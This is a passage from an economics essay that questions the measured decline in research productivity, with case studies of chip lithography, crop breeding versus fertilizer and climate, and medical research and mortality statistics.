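A simpler explanation is that the early steps were larger. Pillai measures the suppliers' contribution by how often new equipment arrived, and the average gap fell from 4.35 years to about two. But each early generation shrank transistors by about 40%, compared with about 30% for each later one. By his dates and sizes, transistor length fell about 13% a year from 1971 to 1989 and 17% a year in the following decade, only 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying this by Intel's 1.24 gives 1.7, close to the actual change. On this reading, equipment makers and Intel's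 designers contributed about equally to the speed-up.

Suppliers can also get too much credit, because some of the engineers who made smaller transistors possible worked for the chipmaker. Pillai's model includes a large fixed cost for perfecting production on each new generation of machines, and he cites Intel's estimate that moving to the 0.032-micron generation would cost $7 billion.

Chipmakers have also paid directly for their suppliers' research. Japanese researchers began experiments with EUV lithography in the mid-1980s. In 1997 a consortium led by Intel began paying American national laboratories to develop it, with a budget of about $250 million. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to the research of ASML, the Dutch company that became the only maker of EUV machines. Chipmakers began mass production with EUV in 2019.

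If contributions like those of 2012 appear in the research budgets of both the chipmakers and ASML, adding up the budgets counts them twice. Research can also precede the progress it causes by decades, but Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth in density by the same year's research. With research effort growing 6.8% a year, a ten-year delay would make research productivity look about half its true level. The measured rate of decline would still be correct if the delay stayed the same.

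### Using productivity instead of density

Later versions of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" add a second measure of output, the semiconductor industry's TFP growth from 1975 to 2011. In slides from March 2018, Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity by this measure falls 5-fold with narrow research spending and 11-fold with broad. They repeat these results in the 2020 article for research spending that excludes equipment makers. Including equipment makers makes the falls 7-fold and 13-fold, which means that their spending grew faster than chipmakers' did.

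Most of the difference between the density and TFP results therefore comes from which researchers are counted. When the narrow measure includes equipment makers, research productivity falls 8-fold with density as the output and 7-fold with TFP, over a slightly shorter period. The fall with TFP is 5-fold only when equipment makers are excluded.

In principle, a study that measures chipmakers' output as total factor productivity (TFP) should leave out the equipment makers' researchers, because chipmakers' TFP excludes the gain from better machines. But it excludes that gain only if the statistics account for improvements in the machines. Statisticians calculate the quantity of machines by dividing spending by a price index. If the index treats a better machine as the same machine at a higher price, the calculated quantity is too low, and too much of the growth is attributed to the chipmakers'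 TFP.

Suppose that a chipmaker's output grows 20% in a year, that machines account for 40% of its costs and that its other inputs stay the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that machines last only a year. Spending on them rises 10%, while their true price, adjusted for quality, falls 20%. The second column shows what happens if the price index falls only 5%.

| | Correct price index | Index that misses most of the improvement |
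|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending on machines | 10% | 10% |
| Change in machine prices | −20% | −5% |
| Growth in the quantity of machines | 30% | 15% |
| Contribution to chip output (40% of the line above) | 12 points | 6 points |
| Chipmaker's TFP growth | 8% | 14% |

The chipmaker's measured TFP growth is too high by machines' share of costs times the error in the price index, or 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. The supplier's is too low by the full 15 points, because its sales consist of the same machines. If the supplier's sales are 40% as large as the chipmaker's, the two errors are equal in value, and the price index error shifts 6 points of growth from the supplier to the chipmaker. Dividing the chipmaker's measured 14% by its own research effort makes its researchers look 1.75 times as productive as they are.

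If price indexes improved over time, less and less of the improvement in machines would be wrongly credited to the chipmaker, and its research productivity would appear to fall faster than it did. The 5-fold and 7-fold figures, like the 11-fold and 13-fold ones, correspond to two extremes, in which the statistics either remove all of the improvement in machines from the chipmakers' TFP or leave it all in.

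Errors in chip prices also affect the result. Pillai points out that a change in demand or competition can make chip prices fall faster with no change in technology. The quality-adjusted price indexes he cites fell about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004, while Intel's performance growth had slowed to 23% a year. He thinks the difference probably arises because the two series cover different years, but a study using prices would find a much milder slowdown than one using performance.

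### Machine prices and research spending in 2025

Recent EUV machines show how difficult the adjustment is. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts ASML's sales of EUV systems at €11.6 billion in 2025, up 39%. The *Financial performance* chapter of ASML's annual report shows that the number of machines rose only from 44 to 48, so average revenue per machine rose from about €190 million to about €240 million. High-NA machines, which cost roughly €350 million each, explain little of this, since ASML counted only two of them in its sales in 2024 and four in 2025.

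Most of the increase came from a new standard model that prints 220 wafers an hour instead of 160. On its results call (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*), ASML described the price rise as "commensurate" with the rise in speed. A price index that counted machines would therefore show steep inflation, while one that counted capacity, which is 37.5% higher on the new model, would show almost none. If a chipmaker replaced an old machine with a new one, all the extra wafers would count as the chipmaker's own gain under the first index, and none would under the second.

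Neither index would capture everything that matters to a buyer. Speed is fairly easy to measure, but a High-NA machine is expensive mainly because it prints finer features, and the value of those features depends on the chips that customers later make with the machine.

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, 9.2% more than in 2024, and expected to spend about €1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its 2025 research spending was 14.4% of sales, so the buyer of an average EUV machine in effect paid for about €35 million of ASML's research but recorded the whole price as capital spending.

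Much of ASML's research went towards printing more wafers per hour, keeping installed machines running, cutting the cost of older types of machine and inspecting finished wafers, rather than making transistors smaller. Faster machines make chips cheaper but not denser, so Moore's law does not capture the results of this work, even though the research total includes its cost. Bloom and colleagues also mention a recent shift in chip research from speed towards saving energy. If work on goals other than density takes a larger share of research spending than it did in the 1970s, part of the 18-fold fall in research productivity comes from a change in researchers' goals.

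## Crop yields: plant breeding and fertilizer

A crop's yield is the harvest per acre. Plant breeders raise it by developing better varieties, but farmers can raise it with the same variety by using more fertilizer, irrigating, or planting seeds closer together, and a run of good weather also raises it. A study of chips can account for better equipment by including the equipment makers' researchers in its count, but extra sunshine or fertilizer adds no researchers to count, so a study of yields has to subtract their effect from the measure of progress.

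Bloom and colleagues measure progress in farming by growth in average yields on American farms. They acknowledge that these yields are "subject to many influences, including choice of inputs". They smooth the figures to remove sudden changes, which are mostly due to weather, but they do not subtract the effect of fertilizer, irrigation or denser planting.

### Which researchers to count

Bloom and colleagues count research effort in two ways. The narrow measure includes only research on seeds, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. The table gives their results for 1969 to 2009.

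| Crop | Rise in seed research | Change in research productivity | Rise in seed and crop protection research | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold fall | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall |

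Both versions use the same harvest figures. Corn's yield growth slowed by a factor of about 2.3, and the rest of the fall in its research productivity in each version comes from the growth of research effort. Cotton's yield growth sped up by a factor of about 2.8. Seed research grew by a larger factor, so research productivity fell on that measure, but it rose on the broad measure of research, which grew by a smaller factor.

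The broad measure suits yields better, since yield depends on how much of the crop survives insects and weeds. But both measures leave out research on farm management and machinery, and better management also raises yields. Breeders therefore get credit for gains that came from other researchers or from no research at all.

### Growing old and new varieties side by side

The most direct way to isolate the effect of breeding is to plant old and new varieties side by side, with the same fertilizer in the same season. Researchers then plot each variety's yield against its release year, and the slope of the line is the annual gain from breeding. Extra fertilizer and good weather help every variety in the trial, so they cannot explain the slope.

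*Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains* (Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues, 2022) reviews several trials of this kind. Among well-watered corn hybrids released between 1963 and 2011, yield rose by 81 to 95 kilograms per hectare with each later year of release, or 0.6% to 0.8% a year. In a trial of Argentine hybrids, the gain was 0.83% a year. These rates are about half the 1.5% annual growth that Bloom and colleagues report for average yields across their four crops.

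Rizzo and colleagues think the trials overstate breeding's contribution. Breeders in 1965 selected hybrids that did well under the climate, soils and farming methods of the time. In a modern trial, those hybrids grow under conditions that suit newer hybrids better. Experimenters protect the plots from pests and diseases, but the other mismatches remain.

In two of the studies, the gain was much smaller, and possibly zero, among hybrids released in the last 20 years of the series. If gains from breeding slowed that much while farm yields kept rising, Bloom and colleagues' calculation understates how far breeders' productivity fell.

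### Farm records from Nebraska

Rizzo and colleagues instead start with data from working farms. Three districts in Nebraska require farmers to report their yields and how much nitrogen fertilizer they apply. The study uses these reports for about 3,000 irrigated corn fields a year from 2005 to 2018. Yields averaged 13.2 tonnes per hectare (about 210 bushels an acre) over the period and rose by 186 kilograms per hectare a year.

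They first estimate the effect of the climate with a computer model of corn growth. The model uses each year's actual temperatures, sunlight and carbon dioxide but keeps the hybrid and the farming methods constant, so any upward trend in the simulated yield must come from the climate. The trend was 89 kilograms a year, mostly because cooler weather gave the grain more days to fill.

To estimate the effect of farm management, the researchers asked 268 farmers how their methods had changed between 2005 and 2018, then multiplied each change by its usual effect on yield, taken from published studies. Farmers had raised nitrogen use from 187 to 220 kilograms per hectare, which added about 50 kilograms a year to yields. They had also raised planting density from 7.4 to 8.0 seeds per square metre, which added 28. More spraying against insects and fungus raised yields slightly, while less ploughing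 reduced them by 13 kilograms a year.

Breeding gets whatever remains:

| Source of the gain | Kilograms per hectare per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 89 | 48% |
| Farm management | 73 | 39% |
| Breeding | 24 | 13% |

If these shares are right, dividing the whole yield gain by the number of breeders would make them look nearly eight times as productive as they were.

The 13% is uncertain, however, because it is a remainder and includes any error in the other two estimates. If the crop model overstated the climate's contribution by a quarter, breeding's true share would be about 25%. Rizzo and colleagues accept that errors can accumulate this way, but do not expect them to run consistently in one direction.

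The fields are also unusual. They already yielded 84% of the model's maximum for the climate, and they were irrigated, so any progress breeders made on drought tolerance would hardly show up. The climate will not always be favourable either. Rizzo and colleagues cite a study of irrigated wheat in Mexico between 1968 and 1990, when rising temperatures were lowering yields. Removing the effect of the climate raised the estimated gain from technology from 57 to 103 kilograms a year.

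### Why breeding and fertilizer have no fixed shares

The estimated yield gain from breeding is 0.6% to 0.8% a year in the trials and 0.17% in the Nebraska study. Part of the gap may come from the different years they cover, and another part comes from how breeding and farm management work together.

Modern hybrids tolerate crowding better than older ones, so farmers can plant them closer together. The Nebraska study attributes the whole gain from denser planting to management, although an older hybrid would have gained less from it. Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Counting the 28 kilograms gained from denser planting as a result of breeding instead would raise breeding's share from 13% to 28%. Counting the gain from extra nitrogen as well would raise it to 55%, but that assumption is extreme because older hybrids also respond to nitrogen.

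A simple example shows why better data would not settle the matter. Suppose that we know the yield, in bushels per acre, for every combination of old or new seed with low or high fertilizer:

| | Low fertilizer | High fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Old seed | 80 | 100 |
| New seed | 90 | 140 |

Farmers switched from old seed and low fertilizer to new seed and high fertilizer, and yields rose by 60 bushels, from 80 to 140. How much of that gain we credit to breeding depends on which change we count first. If we change the seed first, yields rise to 90 and then to 140, so we credit breeding with 10 bushels, or 17% of the gain, and fertilizer with 50. If we change the fertilizer first, yields rise to 100 and then to 140, so we credit fertilizer with 20 bushels and breeding with 40, or 67%.

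The new seed alone adds 10 bushels and the fertilizer alone adds 20. The other 30 appear only when farmers use both, so whether they are credited to the seed or the fertilizer depends on which effect is subtracted first. Even in percentages, the seed's contribution depends on fertilizer use, because the new seed raises yields by 12.5% with low fertilizer and by 40% with high fertilizer.

The two methods for measuring breeding's contribution correspond roughly to the two orders. A side-by-side trial compares old and new seed under today's heavy fertilizer (the right-hand column of the table) and would credit breeding with 40 bushels. A study like the one in Nebraska multiplies the extra fertilizer by its effect on recent crops (the bottom row) and would leave 10 bushels for breeding. Both could be accurate and still give estimates of breeders' productivity that differ by a factor of four.

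Each answer is right for a different question. If breeders had stopped work while farmers kept adding fertilizer, the harvest would be 40 bushels smaller. If farmers had never added fertilizer, the breeders' work would have added 10 bushels. The 10-bushel figure may understate what breeders could have achieved, because they would probably have developed different varieties if they had expected farms to use little fertilizer.

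One convention, the Shapley method, averages the results from the two orders and credits breeding with 25 bushels, or 42%. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but no field trial would measure the effect of the seed as 25 bushels.

### Farm TFP

As Clancy points out in *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, yield is one output divided by one input. Farm TFP covers all the crops and livestock farms produce, and counts fertilizer, machinery and labour as inputs alongside land.

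Pardey and Alston, in *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*, calculate that American farm output rose 1.58% a year from 1910 to 2007, while total inputs rose 0.16% a year. Productivity, or output per unit of total input, therefore grew 1.42% a year, nine tenths of the growth in output. Farms used more machinery and chemicals, but 80% less labour. Fertilizer accounts for much more of the growth in yields than of the growth in productivity, because much of the fertilizer and machinery replaced workers and land.

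TFP calculations divide the joint gains from seed and fertilizer year by year. They weight each year's increase in fertilizer by fertilizer's share of costs that year, which in theory reflects how well the varieties then in use responded to it. This gives a definite answer, but the answer would differ if the same changes had happened in another order.

Better inputs can also be mistaken for better farming. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service estimates that improvements in the quality of labour, capital and purchased materials added 0.19 percentage points to annual farm output growth. An index that counted only hours, machines and tonnes would include that gain in TFP. Seed raises the same problem as lithography machines do for chipmakers. If statisticians count improved seed as a larger quantity of seed, farm TFP will leave out the breeders' contribution, and a study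 that divides farm TFP by the number of breeders will underestimate their productivity.

In their 2020 article, Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculation with farm TFP in place of yields. Counting only American research, research productivity fell 3.7% a year between 1970 and 2007, or about 4-fold overall. Counting research worldwide, it fell 5.5% a year between 1980 and 2010. For corn yields, it fell 9.9% a year counting only seed research and 6.2% a year counting crop protection research as well. If researchers' wages had risen one percentage point a year faster than the official series shows, the two TFP-based declines would be 2.7% and 4.5% a year.

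The return to research effort, r, varies widely with the measure of progress used. Farm TFP grew about 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2007, and dividing by the 3.7% fall gives an r of about 0.46. Corn yields grew about 1.4% a year, which gives an r of about 0.14 if only seed research is counted and 0.23 if crop protection research is included. Part of the difference arises because the TFP estimate counts research on all of agriculture.

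The starting date matters too, because total factor productivity (TFP) in farming grew unusually fast in the middle of the century. Pardey and Alston find that it grew 0.83% a year from 1910 to 1950, 2.12% from 1950 to 1990 and 1.16% from 1990 to 2007. Growth was fastest in the 1970s, at 2.46%, and had slowed to 1.03% by the early 2000s. On these figures, slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of about 2.4 in the 4-fold fall in research productivity, and increased research effort for a factor of only about 1.6.

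Pardey and Alston doubt that research caused the surge. They think farms adjusted slowly to earlier inventions, and productivity rose when people left farming and the remaining farms became larger and more specialised. If so, TFP in the 1970s included gains from reorganisation that could happen only once, and comparing later decades with the 1970s exaggerates the fall in research productivity.

State agricultural experiment stations, which do most public farm research in the United States, also cut the share of their research money spent on farm productivity, from 64.6% in 1976 to 53.3% in 2018. More of the money now goes to food safety and the environment, which farm TFP does not measure. This shift is too small to explain much of a 4-fold fall.

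OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* finds the slowdown in TFP as well as in yields, and mentions stagnant research spending as a possible cause. Virginia Tech's *Global farm productivity growth stalls, raising risks for food and markets* (2025) reports that farm TFP worldwide grew only 0.76% a year over the past decade.

### Research that takes decades to pay off

Bloom and colleagues compare research on a crop with the growth of its yield over the next five years. Alston and Pardey's main criticism is that if research spending stagnated first and productivity slowed later, the researchers may have been as productive as ever. A new variety takes years to develop, and farmers take years to adopt it. Eventually pests adapt to it or a better one replaces it. Alston and Pardey also object to dividing research spending by a wage.

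Studies of farm research usually assume that a year's spending starts to raise productivity only after a delay, has its greatest effect many years later, and then fades to nothing after 35 or 50 years. They add up past spending with these weights to get a stock of useful knowledge, N:

N today = w₀ × research this year + w₁ × research last year + w₂ × research the year before, and so on

A = constant × N^b

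Here A is farm TFP, each w is the weight on research from that many years ago, and b is the percentage by which TFP rises when the stock of knowledge rises 1%. Alston and Pardey show that growth in this stock has matched growth in American farm productivity much more closely than growth in yearly research spending has. They also cite a statistical comparison in which a model like Bloom and colleagues', where research has immediate and permanent effects, produced a negative estimate of research's effect on productivity.

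That comparison is weaker evidence for any particular delay. Several different patterns of weights gave similar estimates of the return to research, so the productivity figures alone are not enough to choose among them. Alston and Pardey sensibly base their choice on how long individual technologies took to develop and spread. Those times make an immediate effect very implausible in farming.

The delay between research and its effects weakens the claim that the recent slowdown in productivity reflects worse research. According to Pardey and Alston, growth in American public spending on farm research has been slowing since the mid-twentieth century, and spending began to fall around 2002. Some of the slowdown in farm TFP could be a late result of those decisions. In that case, dividing today's growth by today's research would make today's researchers look less productive than they are.

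However, research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense, which is TFP growth per unit of research, still falls in this model as research grows. If b is 0.3 and research grows 4% a year, the stock of knowledge eventually grows 4% a year too, so TFP grows 1.2% a year. TFP growth stays at that rate while research keeps rising, so growth per unit of research falls about 4% a year, even though each unit of research always adds the same amount to the stock of knowledge.

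The model's prediction is worse if research stops growing. New knowledge eventually only replaces the knowledge that becomes obsolete, and productivity stops rising. Alston and Pardey state this result and accept that productivity growth per unit of research has fallen, but they object to calling that fall a decline in the productivity of researchers.

### New wheat varieties

Alston and Pardey support their objection with a century of records showing which wheat varieties American farmers planted. Counting new varieties comes closer to counting ideas. Farmers adopted about eight new varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed at around 200 full-time equivalents since 1970, so each new variety took about eight scientist-years in the 1990s and about three in the 2010s.

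Current varieties come from earlier research, so Alston and Pardey prefer to divide output by the stock of knowledge, which grew from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017. On this measure, output per unit of research fell until the early 1990s, held steady until about 2000 and then rose.

These figures also cast doubt on the original result for wheat. Bloom and colleagues' 12-fold fall combines a slowdown in yield growth by a factor of about 1.9 with a 6.1-fold rise in seed research. If the number of breeders hardly changed, as Alston and Pardey's count suggests, the fall would be only about 1.9-fold. Research spending after inflation rose from less than $100 million a year in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, with a peak of $189 million in 2012. Even the peak was far below a 6-fold rise. Bloom and colleagues had to divide private research spending among crops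 using shares from several studies, which may partly explain the difference.

The number of new varieties is an imperfect measure of progress, though. Wheat yields grew by a roughly constant number of bushels a year while the number of new varieties more than doubled, so the average new variety added less to yields than before. Seed companies may also release more varieties for commercial reasons, just as firms may patent more of their inventions. The wheat evidence therefore shows that breeders are not finding it harder to produce new varieties, but not that they can raise yields by the same percentage as easily as before.

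Some new varieties were needed to prevent yields from falling. Diseases and insects evolve to overcome a variety's defences, and a changing climate can make it less suitable. The average age of the wheat varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 years in 2019. Preventing a decline doesn't show up as yield growth, so yields and farm TFP both understate breeders' contribution.

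A side-by-side trial of old and new varieties can measure some of this work. Rizzo and colleagues treat the poor performance of old varieties in today's conditions as a bias, and it is one if the aim is to measure how much breeders have raised the highest possible yield. But if farmers still had only the old varieties, they would have to grow them in today's conditions, so the poor performance is part of the loss that breeders have prevented. A trial that protects every plot from pests and diseases leaves out much of that loss.

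## Mortality: medical research, public health and behaviour

Death rates fall for many reasons besides research. People smoke less, drink cleaner water and get to a hospital sooner. Doctors also diagnose some diseases earlier, which can make patients seem to live longer when they do not.

### Years of life saved per paper

In most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues measure progress as a percentage growth rate. Life expectancy does not grow that way. In the United States it has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so for medicine they count years of life instead. For a single disease, they calculate

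years of life saved = share of deaths caused by the disease × years lost by an average victim × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose a disease causes 20% of deaths, shortens its average victim's life by 10 years, and becomes 2% less deadly in a year. The gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.04 years of life per person, or 40 years per 1,000 people.

Research spending is hard to divide among diseases, so the study measures research effort by the number of papers on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical publications. A narrower measure counts only papers on clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. The table gives the results for cancer from 1975 to 2006 and for heart disease from 1968 to 2011. The first column of figures can be calculated from the others.

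| Disease | Years of life saved | Rise in papers | Fall in productivity per paper | Rise in trials | Fall in productivity per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 2.9-fold rise | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1.4-fold fall | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | almost no change | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

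The two estimates of the fall in cancer research productivity, 1.2-fold and 4.8-fold, use the same numerator. They differ only because the number of trials grew by a factor four times as large as the number of papers did. Neither count is a good measure of research. Trials vary greatly in size, and if researchers now publish more papers for the same amount of work, counting papers overstates both the growth of effort and the fall in productivity.

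The measured trend also depends on the dates chosen. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Bloom and colleagues also count new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while approvals per unit of effort fell 5-fold. Smoking and clean water cannot affect the count of approvals, but it gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

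The cancer and heart disease figures are open to different errors because Bloom and colleagues measure mortality differently for each disease. For heart disease they use deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, so a fall in smoking counts as progress. For cancer they use the share of patients aged 50 and over who are still alive five years after diagnosis. That share leaves out people who quit smoking and never get lung cancer, although average survival rises a little when one of the deadlier cancers becomes rarer.

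### Earlier diagnosis and five-year survival

The US National Cancer Institute illustrates the main problem with survival rates by describing a man who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after developing a cough, and dies at 70. Five-year survival for patients like him is 0%. If a scan had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, five-year survival would be 100%. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis can raise the rate without delaying death. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

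Earlier diagnosis lowers the death rate that Bloom and colleagues measure, even if nobody lives longer. They assume that patients die at a constant yearly rate δ, so the share alive after five years is e^(−5δ). They use the negative logarithm of that share, 5δ, as the death rate. Suppose that doctors diagnose every patient one year earlier and everyone dies on the same day as before. Nobody dies in the added year, because every patient was still alive at the later diagnosis date. Five years after the new diagnosis is only four years after the old one, so the share alive is e^(−4δ) and the measured death rate is 4δ, a fifth lower. If five-year survival was 50%, it is now 57%.

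If diagnosis gradually came a year earlier over a decade, the measured death rate would fall about 2% a year. For the disease in the earlier example, the formula would give 40 years of life saved per 1,000 people every year, although nobody had lived any longer. Bloom and colleagues' figure for all cancers peaked at about 100 around 1990 and was about 60 in the 2000s.

Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused symptoms, which is known as overdiagnosis. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* describes this as potentially the larger bias. Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed with cancer and 500 of them die within five years. If screening adds 500 people with harmless tumours, 1,000 of the 1,500 patients survive. Five-year survival rises from 50% to 67%, although the number of deaths is still 500.

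Survival rates can mislead even when patients are compared by how far their cancer has spread. *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2026) uses a hypothetical cancer with five-year survival of 91% when doctors find it early and 16% when they find it late. Slow-growing tumours are more likely to be found early, and patients with them live longer anyway, so this gap does not show that more screening would save lives.

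Earlier diagnosis inflates measured research productivity only while diagnosis keeps getting earlier. Once screening is routine, survival rates stay too high, but screening no longer raises them further. Measured progress then slows, which makes research seem less productive than before. Years of life saved peaked around 1990, about when prostate cancer screening began to spread, so earlier diagnosis could explain part of the rise and fall in cancer research productivity, though nobody has measured how much.

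Some researchers defend five-year survival rates as a measure of progress against cancer. Critics had found that the cancers with the biggest gains in survival did not have the biggest falls in deaths. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, reply that changes in the number of people who get a cancer can hide the effect of better treatment, and they compare survival with deaths per diagnosed case. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* finds a strong correlation between survival and deaths in the United States and Australia after adjusting for growth in diagnoses.

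This defence answers the critics' original point but not the problem of overdiagnosis. In the example with 500 harmless tumours, deaths per diagnosed case fall from 0.5 to 0.33 while survival rises. Both measures appear to improve because the extra diagnoses distort them.

### Heart disease: treatments and risk factors

Counting deaths in the whole population avoids the diagnosis problem, but the count is also affected by everything else that keeps people healthy. *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000* (Ford, Ajani and colleagues, 2007) estimates how much of the fall in deaths came from medical treatment. If the 1980 death rates for each age group had continued, about 679,000 Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of coronary heart disease in 2000. About 338,000 did, which was 341,745 fewer.

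For each treatment, they multiply four numbers. In 2000, American hospitals admitted about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 with heart attacks. Some 84% received aspirin, 5.4% would normally have died within a year, and aspirin cuts that risk by 15%:

102,280 × 0.84 × 0.054 × 0.15 = 696 deaths prevented or postponed

They then subtract the benefit of treatments already in use in 1980 and allow for patients who do not take their pills. They multiply the remaining risks when a patient receives several treatments, so two drugs that each cut the risk by 20% cut it by 36% together. The 84% in the formula reflects access to care. If only 42% of these men had received aspirin, it would have prevented half as many deaths, even with the same medical knowledge.

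The number of deaths prevented by a change in a risk factor can be estimated from the size of the change in the population and its known effect on deaths. Average systolic blood pressure among women aged 55 to 64 fell by 3.09 points between 1980 and 2000. Large studies have found that a fall of 20 points halves the risk of death from heart disease, so this smaller fall cuts it by about 10%. Heart disease killed 26,352 women in this group in 1980, so by this estimate lower blood pressure prevented 2,701 deaths.

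| Cause | Fewer deaths in 2000 | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical treatments | 159,330 | 47% |
| Lower cholesterol | 82,830 | 24% |
| Lower blood pressure | 68,800 | 20% |
| Less smoking | 39,925 | 12% |
| More physical activity | 17,445 | 5% |
| Higher body weight | −25,905 | −8% |
| More diabetes | −33,465 | −10% |
| Unexplained | 32,780 | 10% |

Together the risk factors account for 44% of the fall. The treatment figure is much less certain. When Ford and colleagues set every input to its lowest or highest plausible value at once, they estimate that treatments prevented between 58,000 and 347,000 deaths, and risk factors between 117,000 and 198,000. They also assume that treatments work as well in ordinary practice as in clinical trials, which they acknowledge may overstate the benefit.

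Another problem makes treatments look less important than they were. Ford and colleagues calculate average blood pressure and cholesterol only for people who are not taking medication for them, so that the effects of pills aren't counted as lifestyle changes. But if three people have blood pressures of 120, 130 and 170, and the third starts taking pills and leaves the group, the untreated average falls from 140 to 125 even though the other two are no healthier.

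Guo, Cutler and colleagues (2017), in *Why Have We Been Dying Less from Coronary Heart Disease in the United States?*, adjust for the growing number of people on medication. This lowers the estimate of deaths prevented by changes in risk factors from about 150,000 to 81,000, while the estimate for treatment stays at 159,330. They conclude that treatments account for two thirds of the decline, but that is two thirds of the deaths their model explains. Of the full decline of 341,745 deaths, treatments still account for 47% and risk factors for 24%, and 30% is now unexplained. The results are also sensitive to how much the pills lower blood pressure and cholesterol.

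In the studies from other countries that Ford and colleagues review, risk factors account for 44% to 76% of the fall in deaths. *Temporal trends in mortality due to coronary heart disease in Germany* cites a meta-analysis that also found that risk factors had a larger effect than treatment.

Counting only treatments as a result of research roughly halves the level of research productivity for heart disease but changes the trend much less. Ford and colleagues cite an estimate that treatments caused 40% of the American decline in heart disease deaths between 1968 and 1976, compared with their own estimate of 47% for 1980 to 2000. Counting only these shares would reduce Bloom and colleagues' 5.3-fold fall in research productivity per paper to about 4.5-fold. The two estimates come from different methods, but treatment's share would have had to rise more than fivefold to cancel the fall.

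Rising obesity and diabetes have the opposite effect. They added about 59,000 deaths in 2000, and a study based on death rates counts those deaths against medical research. If these conditions spread faster in later decades, they also made measured research productivity fall faster than it otherwise would have.

### Cancer: prevention, screening and treatment

*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar calculation for five cancers. It simulates the American population with 1975 medical care (1990 for prostate cancer) and pre-1964 smoking habits, then adds the changes that actually happened.

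| Cancer | Deaths averted | Due to prevention or screening | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

Less smoking prevented 3.39 million of these deaths, more than half of the total. Bloom and colleagues' cancer figures leave out most of this gain, the largest against cancer in this period, because they use survival rates, which hardly reflect prevention. They also include spurious gains from earlier diagnosis, so they could overstate or understate overall progress.

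As with seed and fertilizer, the shares depend on the order of counting. Goddard and colleagues count treatment first, then credit screening with the further deaths it prevents. A better drug reduces the benefit of finding a tumour early, so screening would get more credit if they counted it first.

For breast cancer, the order in which measures are counted seems to matter little. Caswell-Jin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Breast Cancer Mortality in the US*, estimate the effect of each measure on its own and divide it by the sum of these effects. They also credit screening with 25% of the reduction in mortality, alongside 47% for treating cancer that has not spread to distant organs and 29% for treating cancer that has.

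Their study also shows how a death rate can understate medical progress. Breast cancer deaths fell from 48 per 100,000 women in 1975 to 27 in 2019, a drop of 21. But the disease became more common, and in the models an estimated 64 women per 100,000 would have died in 2019 without the new treatments and screening. By that estimate, medicine prevented 37 deaths per 100,000, nearly twice the observed fall.

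### The dispute over clean water

Over a longer period, public works also affect the gains in life expectancy used to measure research productivity. American life expectancy rose about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, twice the later rate. If the early gains came mainly from water pipes and filters, the slowdown is weak evidence that medical research has become less productive.

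In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared death rates in 13 American cities before and after the cities began to filter and chlorinate their water. The cities did this at different times, so Cutler and Miller could use the other cities to allow for trends that affected all of them. They concluded that clean water caused 43% of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936 and 74% of the fall in infant mortality.

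Some of this was an arithmetic error, which Cutler and Miller later corrected in an *Erratum*. They had estimated that clean water lowered the logarithm of the infant death rate by 0.46, and had read this as a 46% fall. Since e^(−0.46) is 0.63, the fall was 37%. Infant mortality fell 62% overall, so clean water's share of the fall was 59%. Its share of the fall in total mortality became 41%.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, found that 79 of Cutler and Miller's 410 infant death counts had been copied wrongly. With the correct counts, the estimated reduction in infant mortality from filtration falls from 35% to about 12%. Cutler and Miller accept that these counts were wrong and that the effect on infants is smaller.

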